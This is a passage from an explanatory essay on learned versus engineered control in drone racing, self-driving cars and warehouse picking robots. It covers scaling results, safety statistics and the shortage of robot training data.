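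Only parts of Swift were learned. One trained network detected the corners of gates in camera images, and another produced commands for thrust and rotation rates. Between them, conventional software tracked the drone's motion from images and inertial measurements, compared the detected gates with a map of the track, and combined the estimates in a Kalman filter, a standard method for weighing uncertain measurements.

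Kaufmann and colleagues also corrected the simulator. They recorded about 50 seconds of real flight with motion capture, then fitted one statistical model to the errors in the drone's estimate of its own state and another to the errors in its simulated acceleration. They then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. In simulated tests with noisy sensing or realistic aerodynamics, neither an uncorrected learned policy nor one trained with randomised physics could complete a lap, and trajectory tracking also failed. Choosing learning over optimal control was therefore not enough, and less than a minute of real flight data made a large difference. Another round of corrections brought almost no improvement.

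### The Abu Dhabi races

Swift had raced in its developers' own arena, where they could use motion capture to prepare. In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi banned motion capture and gave every team a drone with one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, built at Delft University of Technology. It completed two laps of an 11-gate track in as little as 16.56 seconds and knocked out three human world champions. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) calls this the first AI victory over a human pilot in an international drone race.

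The heats were less one-sided in speed than the title suggests, because none of the three human opponents recorded a finishing time against MonoRace, and neither drone recorded one in the final.

MonoRace went further than Swift in replacing engineered control, but it kept engineered state estimation.

| Job | Swift | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding gates in images | Trained network | Trained network, then a hand-written corner detector |
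| Estimating position and speed | Motion tracking, gate map and Kalman filter | Gate map, drone model and Kalman filter |
| Choosing commands | Trained network | Trained network |
| Producing motor signals | Conventional controller | The same trained network |
| Preparing for differences from the simulator | Corrections fitted to real flights | Widely randomised physics |

The control network has three layers of 64 neurons and runs 500 times a second on the drone's small flight-control chip. It flew so aggressively that it exceeded the accelerometer's 16 g limit, which corrupted the position estimate and caused crashes. The team engineered the software to use the prediction of a physics model of the drone whenever the accelerometer reading disagreed too much with it. The network that won the time trial crashed in two of four flights without this fix and completed all three flights with it.

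A human won the next major contest in January 2026, when MinChan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five races to four. According to the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), which ran the championship, TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds. In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Dajani (2026) reports that Kim often let the drone lead in the early heats and flew cleanly behind it, which helped him when it crashed. In the deciding race, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover. A TII researcher told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones could also cause trouble.

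Other drones remain a problem for these systems. MonoRace couldn't detect them and flew into one in a four-drone race in 2025. In a similar race in 2026, only one of the four drones completed the track cleanly. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its policies their opponents' positions, but these come from a 42-camera motion capture system.

### Flying from pixels

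An end-to-end policy would also replace the state estimator. *Dream to Fly* (2025) trained a policy to fly from camera images using model-based reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to predict the consequences of actions. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes its policy as the first vision-based racing policy to go directly from pixel-level inputs to motor commands. The policy runs entirely on the drone, without manual calibration of the camera's angle.

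During training, SkyDreamer's predictive model also learns to output the drone's true state, which the simulator supplies. People therefore still decide that the model should represent position and speed, but the network learns how to estimate them. Bahnam and colleagues judged in January 2026 that vision-based end-to-end policies were promising but had not yet matched the best modular systems. They see a reason to pursue such policies because their own control network is designed for a perfect position estimate, which it never receives.

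### How far the racing results extend

These races provide little evidence about the value of large datasets. The control networks are tiny, Swift's main training run took 50 minutes on one workstation, and a drone's maximum thrust limits how much faster any controller can fly. Simulation that required little compute was enough to make learning competitive, but nobody has shown that much more simulation would keep improving lap times.

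The tracks are also known in advance. Swift and MonoRace both locate themselves using a map of the gates, and MonoRace relies on the gates being rectangular. Zhao and colleagues argue that learned racing policies overfit to one track, while model-based controllers generalise more easily. In *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem by giving the network gate positions relative to the drone, so that it could adapt when the track changed. Retraining for an hour is practical before a race, but not for a rescue drone entering an unfamiliar building.

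Races are also short, and a crash usually damages only the drone. MonoRace's most reliable network succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights of roughly 23 seconds each, or about one failure every three minutes. Most of those failures came from hardware or development problems, but they would still be failures on a delivery route. The team raced its fastest network against the human pilots rather than its most reliable one, which was sensible for a race but would be a bad choice for a drone carrying parcels over a street.

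## Self-driving cars built as one network or as modules

Driving is harder to automate than drone racing because the route changes with every trip, other people are on the road, and a crash can kill someone. But developers of self-driving cars have far more data than researchers who work with drones or robot arms, because people already drive cars and a computer can record each trip. Waymo and Tesla, which use different designs, now carry passengers in US cities without anyone at the wheel, so there is some evidence about how much structure a driving system needs.

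### The modular design

Suppose a cyclist ahead of a self-driving car is approaching a parked van. In a classic modular system, perception software turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and bounding box. Prediction software estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds, and here the cyclist will probably swing out around the van. Planning software then chooses the car's path and speed, and might slow the car until the cyclist has passed the van. A controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

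Most modular systems use several types of sensor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that cameras can read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures 3D shape with laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Many systems also have a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, which engineers prepare in advance.

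Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, and its early software had even more parts. One model detected pedestrians, another tracked cars, and another recognised when a light turned green. Separate parts are easy to test, and mistakes are easy to trace, as with the mug pipeline. But a part can pass on only what its designers chose to include, so if the cyclist glances over a shoulder before swinging out, a box with only a position and a speed leaves out the glance.

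### End-to-end driving from ALVINN to Tesla

End-to-end driving dates back to at least the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a network with 29 hidden units that steered a van using a coarse camera image and laser range readings. In 2016, researchers at NVIDIA trained a convolutional network to steer a car from camera images, using about 72 hours of human driving. To limit compounding errors, they mounted extra cameras to the left and right of centre and labelled those images with the steering that would return the car to its lane.

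These systems followed roads but couldn't complete an ordinary trip alone. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Jyh-Jing Hwang rates a research car that drifts across its path as roughly level 2, meaning a person must supervise the driving. Hwang contrasts it with Waymo's level 4 system, which needs no supervision in the places and conditions it was designed for.

Tesla sells a level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (FSD) to ordinary drivers. Before version 12, trained networks handled perception, but programmers had written much of the code that decided what the car should do. Version 12 reached customers in early 2024. Tesla said in its release notes that a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets. By the end of that year, Tesla had extended the approach to motorways. The number of deleted lines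 doesn't show that the network drives better, and Tesla hasn't published a controlled comparison of the old and new versions.

Tesla has also published little about how the later versions work. In October 2025 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a network that takes in video from several cameras, navigation directions, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs steering and acceleration. He said it can also output intermediate results that people can inspect, such as a 3D map of occupied space. The network doesn't have to use these results to drive.

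### What Waymo runs

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with a large learned model at its centre, so the common view of Waymo as the hand-coded alternative to Tesla is out of date. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar readings for quick reactions. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this part can signal that the car should turn around even if the lane is physically clear. A third part, the decoder, uses both sets of results to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths for the car.

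These parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. During training, the error signal can travel back from the planned path to the sensor inputs, so perception can learn to keep the information that planning needs, perhaps including the cyclist's glance. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a format chosen by people. Waymo uses these structured outputs to check the car's plans, run simulations efficiently and score driving during training.

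The full model is too large for a car's computer, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce its results. A separate validation layer checks every path the student proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can overrule the student. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it isn't just hand-written rules.

Human driving was once Waymo's main source of training data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Software called the Critic looks for poor driving on driverless trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains on them. This resembles DAgger, except that software does much of the work DAgger gives to an expert. Waymo also trains the driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator where other road users react to it.

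Waymo's account of its history resembles the argument of *The Bitter Lesson*. Waymo says that its many specialised modules became unmaintainable, and that fewer, larger models learn from data what matters instead of relying on "brittle human priors". It also describes its maps as a prior, but treats them as one more input, so the car can respond to a detour or a temporary stop sign.

Yet Waymo rejects the final step to a pure end-to-end policy. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says such systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates. His claim deserves to be taken seriously because Waymo had tried the approach and had plenty of data for it. But Waymo hasn't published the comparison, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the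 company with the biggest head start.

Waymo runs a modular system made largely of learned parts that train together, while Tesla runs something much closer to an end-to-end policy. The two companies disagree mostly about what else to build around the learned components.

### How driving improves with scale

The most detailed public evidence on scaling in driving also comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 transformers on about 500,000 hours of driving (447,000 by their itemised count). Human safety drivers did all the driving, so this was large-scale behaviour cloning. The transformers ranged from 900,000 to 118 million parameters.

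Each network received five seconds of traffic history and predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users. The history consisted of road users' positions, speeds and sizes, along with road lines and traffic light states, all of which perception software had extracted. The networks chose each movement from a fixed set of small displacements, so the task resembled predicting the next word in a text.

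For a fixed amount of computation, a larger network can train on fewer examples, so there is a best compromise between size and data. Baniodeh and colleagues found it by training networks of different sizes at each of seven compute budgets and fitting a curve to the results. The best network size *N* and number of examples *D* grew with compute *C* as

$$N \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.44}$$

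With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. When the researchers say that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, they mean that the ratio of the exponents is roughly 1.5.

The best driving network was also about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same compute, and needed much more data for its size. The researchers suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so the network needs many hours of driving to encounter less common situations. The small size is useful in a car, where a huge network would be too slow.

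The lowest prediction loss at each budget followed

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty$$

where *a* is positive and *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *L*_∞ is a floor, like *E* in the crossover model, and including it made the curve fit significantly better. If the floor comes from the unpredictability of people, no amount of compute will remove it. But Baniodeh and colleagues suspect their own set-up, in particular the limited dataset, the overlap between training examples and the basic description of the scene that perception supplied. If the last of these is responsible, the hand-chosen interface is limiting what scale can achieve.

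Lower prediction loss doesn't guarantee better driving, because errors compound. The researchers therefore briefly trained the networks to plan for one car along a given route, then ran them in a simulator with recorded and simulated traffic. Ten times a second, the planner generated 128 possible paths and chose one for the car to follow until the next plan. It favoured paths that were close to the others and made progress.

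Simulated failures fell as training compute increased, again roughly following a power law with a floor, though the researchers say their compute range was too narrow to establish a power law for failures. The decline is encouraging for behaviour cloning, since earlier studies had found little connection between prediction scores and closed-loop driving. Those studies compared different designs, while this one changed only the scale. However, a scenario also counted as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the measure mixes safety with similarity to human driving.

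Observing other road users may ease the shortage of robot data. Networks trained only on their movements could predict the Waymo car's own movements. Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrated driving. A car passes hundreds of other drivers on an ordinary trip, so it can collect useful examples without anyone driving to provide demonstrations. All of the observations came from Waymo's own sensors, though, and ordinary video might be less useful.

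End-to-end driving models show similar trends. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study that trained a family of such models on up to 30,000 hours of data. It found that performance followed a power law in the amount of data, and that adding more examples of rare situations brought large gains. *GAIA-1* (2023) describes a model that learns to generate driving video, built by Wayve, a British company that favours end-to-end driving. Its developers predicted its final performance from models trained with less than a twentieth of the compute.

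Gains from more data can level off early in smaller settings. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), policies trained by behaviour cloning improved with more data in a simulator but approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. None of these studies included an engineered planner, so they can't show at what scale, if any, a learned system overtakes one.

### Mobileye's case for separate parts

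Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver assistance systems to carmakers, has made the most detailed argument for building self-driving systems as modules. In a 2016 paper, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer, and Amnon Shashua, its chief executive, constructed cases in which reaching extremely high accuracy takes exponentially more examples with end-to-end training than with training separate modules that each have meaningful outputs.

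Suppose, for example, that the right action depends on the type of road user, the type of junction and the weather, with ten possibilities for each. Three separate modules could learn to recognise the 30 possibilities, and a planner could combine their outputs. A network that learned each combination separately would need examples of 1,000 situations, many of them rare. With six such factors, the modules would need to recognise 60 possibilities, while the network would need examples of a million combinations.

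The proof doesn't show that real driving networks behave this badly. A network that has learned to recognise snow at one junction can often recognise it at another, so it doesn't treat every combination as new. Engineers can also train a single network to output the intermediate facts, which gives it much of the same help. But the risk is real in the rarest situations, where a network has few examples and has to rely on the general patterns it has learned.

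Mobileye's second concern is checking that a system is safe enough. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and their colleague Shaked Shammah proposed a target of one death per billion hours of driving, about a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. They estimated that confirming this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and said that a change to the software could mean starting again. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven less than 1% of that distance without a human driver.

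For perception, they use two redundant subsystems, one relying on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar, and each must be able to support safe driving by itself. If each makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Developers can then test each subsystem with far less driving than they'd need to test the whole. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a strange object or a violent storm can confuse both subsystems at once.

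Mobileye's answer for planning is a set of explicit rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The simplest gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as possible, at *b*_max, while the rear car accelerates at *a* until it reacts and then brakes at only *b*_min. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, ρ is 0.5 s, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*_min is 4 m/s² and *b*_max is 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 26 metres.

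A rule like this can check any planner, learned or not. A car that obeys it will not run into the car ahead, however unusual the situation, as long as perception is right and the assumptions hold. Someone also has to choose the numbers in the rule. Raising *b*_min from 4 to 6 cuts the distance to about 15 metres, which makes traffic smoother but reduces the safety margin.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz have also argued that end-to-end training moves hand-written rules instead of removing them. Many people roll through stop signs, so a network that imitates ordinary drivers will learn to do the same unless engineers filter those clips out of the training data. This is a version of Brooks's objection, because engineers still use human judgement when they select the data.

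### What the interfaces leave out

Wayve and Tesla reply that people can't list in advance everything a planner might need. In a 2021 paper, Alex Kendall and other Wayve researchers argued that the standard way of dividing up the driving task was left over from decisions made a decade earlier, and proposed learning the driving system from data instead. Elluswamy gave two examples in October 2025. In the first, a car has to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane. People make this choice easily, but it is hard to write down how bad a puddle is compared with an empty oncoming lane. In the second, some chickens want to cross the road, while some geese are content to stand in it. Perception software could label both groups "bird" and leave out whether they are about to cross.

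This is a strong objection to a planner that receives only boxes and labels. It is much weaker against Waymo's current design, in which the parts exchange both structured outputs and learned embeddings that can carry such details.

Part of the objection does apply to Waymo's validation layer. A check that relies on traffic laws and a simplified description of the scene could reject the sensible detour around the puddle. Developers have to weigh such false alarms against the accidents the check prevents, and a car that stops unnecessarily can also be dangerous.

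Waymo's design also doesn't fully meet Mobileye's call for two subsystems that can each drive alone. It merges camera, lidar and radar readings in one learned encoder, so a fault in that encoder could affect all three. Merging the readings probably improves perception in ordinary conditions, since the network can combine weak evidence from several sensors, but it makes failures harder to treat as independent.

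### Driverless safety records

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's safety page compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
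| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

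Waymo has improved on human drivers much more in some kinds of crash than in others. At human rates, its cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the expected number was 169 and the actual number was 88. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded group, found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40% less often, according to Smart Cities Dive. This helps to explain the smaller improvement in front-to-rear crashes, because careful driving can do less to prevent a distracted driver from hitting the car from behind.

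The same IIHS study is a useful check on Waymo's own figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) finds 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes a person would normally report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, close to the company's own estimate.

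Tesla has a much shorter driverless record. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without an in-car safety monitor by 3 September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. The fleet had over 1,300 vehicles by then, mostly in Texas and Florida.

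Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. A machine-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), gives 4.99 million km (about 3.1 million miles) in seven cities, with no injuries and no airbag deployments. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. If the count and the estimate are right, the lack of injuries is very unlikely to be luck. But a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would average about two injury crashes over the same distance, and would have none about one time in eight. Tesla's record is therefore too short to show whether its cars are safer or less safe than Waymo's.

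Counts of all reported crashes look much worse for Tesla. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash per 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate that Tesla gives for human drivers. The estimate is based on only about 14 crashes, some of them trivial, such as backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph. Companies have to report contacts like this to the government, while most drivers wouldn't report them to the police.

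Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS judged 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars to be serious enough for a typical police report. If the same share applied to Tesla's crashes, Tesla would have about 3.9 such crashes per million miles, close to the 4.06 that IIHS found for human drivers and about three times Waymo's 1.28. This estimate is very rough, because the 22% comes mainly from Waymo and Cruise cars and Tesla's software has changed since.

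More recent reports have the same problem. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first two months of Cybercab service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the eight crashes happened during driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board. A count of eight crashes and a company report of no injuries in service can therefore both be accurate.

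Tesla also has a lot of data from customers who supervise FSD, but this measures the software and the driver together. Tesla compares their collision rate with a national average that it calculates from government data, so cars, drivers and roads may all differ between the two groups. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter by a critic of the company, counts 414 crashes on non-highway roads in which airbags deployed and Tesla driver assistance was involved in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% in a year. Some of that increase must come from greater use, since miles driven also rose. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further deaths and note that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

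Regulators have questioned both companies. On the day Cybercab service began, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla certified a car without conventional controls or mirrors as meeting federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit has little to do with the car's driving software. NHTSA is also evaluating a petition that relies on three video links, but has not yet decided whether to investigate (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

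In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December to fix the fault. In January 2026, according to Fortune, Waymo reported that one of its cars had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A fleet can have a very good average crash rate and still have a specific weakness, which engineers need to be able to find and correct.

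### Why these records don't isolate the architecture

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. It doesn't establish that modular systems are safer than end-to-end policies, because the companies using them differ in too many other ways.

Sensors are the most obvious difference. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds lidar and radar. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility in Waymo's tests was far better with all three, and that AI can't make up for what the sensors don't detect. But a company could train an end-to-end network on lidar and radar too, or build a modular system that uses only cameras. So if a camera-only car misses a dark object at night, this doesn't show that an end-to-end network was the wrong choice.

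Where the cars operate matters nearly as much. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Two equally good systems could have crash rates that differ by a factor of three if one drove mostly in San Francisco and the other mostly in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for location within cities, but there is no common adjustment for both fleets. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

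Maps, remote help and caution also affect the results. A detailed map helps both hand-written and trained planners. Both companies have staff who can assist a car remotely, and Motorhead points to five interventions by Tesla's remote operators in the latest federal crash reports. A company can also lower its crash rate by avoiding bad weather or difficult streets. The drone studies found that learning looked better when researchers had tuned the rival controller badly, and nobody has compared the two companies' cars under matched conditions.

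A proper test would change only the architecture and keep the cars, sensors, maps, training data and streets the same. Waymo is well placed to run one, and Thirumalai's remarks suggest that it has done something similar privately. Until a company publishes such a test, the best evidence is how Waymo's design has changed. Its engineers had the same goal throughout, and they replaced many small modules with a few large learned ones but kept the maps, the structured outputs and the independent check.

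Tesla's fast expansion could still be evidence for end-to-end driving. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla's robotaxi service, which began with 10 to 12 cars in June 2025, took under 18 months. If a network needs less preparation for each new city, Tesla's advantage could grow. But Tesla started with much better chips and training methods than Waymo had in 2009, and it could collect data from millions of customers' cars. Waymo also sped up, driving its next 10 million miles in a year.

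## Warehouse picking and the shortage of robot data

Waymo and Tesla could record huge amounts of ordinary driving, but hardly anyone operates a robot arm in daily life. So developers of picking robots have had to create most of their training data themselves.

In bin picking, a robot moves objects one at a time from a jumbled heap to another place, such as a shipping box. The heap might contain a book, a bag of socks and a bottle of shampoo, each partly hidden by the others. Depth cameras often miss thin parts, and no camera measures weight or friction. A warehouse may also stock too many products to model in advance, so matching camera data to stored object models won't work for every product. But a failed grasp usually does little damage, and the robot can try again.

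### Calculating which grasps will hold

Ken Goldberg's laboratory at Berkeley kept the physics of grasping but used it to produce training data. In *Dex-Net 2.0*, Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) sampled up to 100 grasps for a two-fingered gripper on each of 1,500 3D object models. For every grasp, they calculated how well the fingers could resist forces and torques that might dislodge the object. They repeated the calculation with small random changes in friction and in the positions of the object and gripper, then averaged the results. A grasp counted as good if its average exceeded a threshold and the gripper didn't hit anything.

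The researchers then rendered the image a depth camera would record and added noise. This gave them 6.7 million examples, about 21% of them good grasps, without using a robot. A network with 18 million parameters learned to estimate the probability *Q* that a grasp *u* would succeed, given a depth image *y*. The robot then executes

$$u^{*} = \arg\max_{u \in C} Q_\theta(u, y)$$

where *C* is a set of candidate grasps that the arm can reach without a collision. Conventional geometry proposes the candidates and the network only ranks them, so this is a modular system.

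Mahler and colleagues compared the network with an engineered system that matched each object to a stored model and looked up a grasp. Each object lay alone on a table. On eight awkward shapes for which both systems had models, the engineered system succeeded in 95% of trials and the network in 93%. On ten new household objects, the engineered system fell to 52% and the network to 80%. With a more thorough search for candidate grasps, the network reached 94% on a different set of 40 household objects.

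*Learning Ambidextrous Robot Grasping Policies* (2019) describes a later version, which picked from heaps of up to 50 new objects using a two-fingered gripper and a suction cup. Engineers usually write rules for choosing between such tools, but this robot had a separately trained network for each one. Both networks scored grasps on the same physical scale, and the robot used whichever grasp scored higher. It succeeded 95% of the time and made 300 successful picks an hour, with about 16 failures an hour.

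### Learning from real attempts

Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google instead collected real grasps for *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), running between 6 and 14 robot arms over two months and recording about 800,000 attempts. The arms began with random movements, which picked something up 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the objects. The system automatically labelled each attempt by checking whether the fingers had closed completely and by comparing pictures of the bin before and after the arm dropped whatever it held. People only had to switch on the system and change the objects.

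The trained network predicted whether a movement would lead to a successful grasp, and the robot updated its choice of movement two to five times a second. This closed-loop control let the robot correct its aim on the way down.

Levine and colleagues also measured roughly how much data the network needed to match a hand-designed system. Over the first 20 grasps from a bin of new objects, the hand-designed system failed 35% of the time. The network failed 45% of the time after training on about the first eighth of the attempts, 32.5% after the first quarter, 22.5% after half and 17.5% after all of them. It therefore matched the hand-designed system at around 200,000 attempts. These figures imply a scaling exponent of about 0.45, so halving the failure rate took between four and five times as many attempts.

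That exponent probably exaggerates the value of more data, because the later attempts were longer and more successful, and each failure rate comes from only 80 grasps. The engineered system was also at a disadvantage because its camera was about a metre from the table and couldn't resolve small, flat objects. Many practical systems avoid this problem by mounting a camera on the wrist.

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used reinforcement learning so that the robot could plan beyond its next movement. Their network estimates the value *Q* of giving command *a* in situation *s*, and training pushes the estimate towards

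$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the situation that follows and γ discounts later rewards. The robot earns 1 for holding an object above a certain height at the end and loses 0.05 for each step before that. Pushing two blocks apart earns nothing by itself, but it can have a high value if it makes the next grasp easier. The robot learned to do this, and also to let go of a slipping object and grip it again.

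The team collected 580,000 attempts with seven arms over four months, using about 800 robot hours. A network trained on these succeeded 87% of the time on new objects. After another 28,000 attempts made with the latest version of the policy, its success rate reached 96%. As with DAgger, a relatively small amount of data from the policy's own behaviour was very useful. When the robot had to empty a bin without replacing the objects, success over 30 attempts was 76%, partly because the last few objects were small and stuck in corners.

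| System | Training data | Robot time for training | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dex-Net 2.0 | 6.7 million calculated grasps | None | 80% and 94%, single objects |
| Later Dex-Net system | 5 million calculated grasps | None | 95%, heaps |
| Levine and colleagues | 800,000 real attempts | 6 to 14 arms, two months | 82.5%, emptying a bin |
| QT-Opt | 608,000 real attempts | About 800 hours for the first 580,000 | 96% with objects replaced, 76% emptying a bin |

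The tests used different objects and grippers, so they can't show which method was best, but they do show that data calculated from physics could replace real attempts for choosing a grasp. The calculations were enough because the network only had to estimate whether a grasp was likely to hold, not exactly how the object would slide.

QT-Opt also relied on some engineering. Random commands would rarely have succeeded with its larger set of possible actions, so the first data came from a hand-written policy that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. The learned policy took over once its success rate reached 50%. In a separate comparison, adding the gripper's height and whether it was open to the network's inputs raised success from 53% to 70%.

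### The 100,000-year data gap

Picking up an object is one skill, and a general-purpose robot would need thousands. In 2025, Goldberg estimated that large vision-language models, which handle both images and text, were trained on data that would take one person about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest reported set of teleoperation data was about one year long, or roughly 100,000 times smaller. Goldberg added that at the current rate of collection, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

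He credits the conversion from data to years to a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the calculation, but we can roughly reconstruct it. Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 175 million tokens a year, or 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years. This fits the "tens of trillions" that Potter gives for today's biggest models. GPT-3, the language model that persuaded many people of the power of scale in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, which the same reader would finish in about 1,700 years. If a robot needs only to match GPT-3, the gap is therefore almost 60 times smaller.

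The 100,000-year figure measures an amount of data and is a poor forecast of how long collection will take. If developers collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount annually, they would pass the target in 17 years. Collection has grown quickly. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, the company Generalist had gathered over half a million hours of data, or 57 years, by 2026, using pincers worn by people instead of mounted on robots.

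Goldberg doesn't expect to wait 100,000 years either, but in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that humanoids able to work as surgeons or butlers wouldn't arrive within ten years. Sergey Levine, who led the Google arm experiment and later co-founded Physical Intelligence, is much more optimistic. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* gives 2030 as his median estimate for when robots will be able to run a household alone.

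### Whether hours of text and hours of robot data are comparable

An hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens, but the number of tokens in an hour of robot data depends on how you count them. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post responding to Goldberg, assumes one useful token per camera frame at ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. The post notes that each image contains at least hundreds of tokens, which would make millions an hour, but it leaves most of them out because successive frames are nearly identical.

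The warehouse model PRIME-1 shows that a token count can be a poor measure of robot data. MH&L News' *AI Foundation Model for Warehouse Robots* reports that it trained on over a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3, but these tokens are small patches of images, mostly of parcels. Counted in tokens, there was hardly a data gap in 2025, yet nobody would expect PRIME-1 to do an unrelated task such as cooking. Neither way of counting measures variety, which is probably the scarcest part of robot data.

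### Ways to close the gap faster

The blog post also tries to calculate how quickly developers could close the gap. Its target is two trillion tokens, the size of the training set for the language model Llama 2. At ten useful tokens a second, one robot would need over 6,000 years. The post multiplies this by ten to allow for idle and uninformative time, and rounds up to 70,000 years. It then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots, ten years of simulated data for each year of robot data, and ten years of human video as well:

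$$\frac{70{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10 \times 10} = 0.7 \text{ years}$$

The last step overstates the amount of data, because one year of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video add up to 21 years, not 100. The corrected estimate is about 3.3 years, which is still far shorter than Goldberg's figure. According to the post, such a project would cost around a billion dollars.

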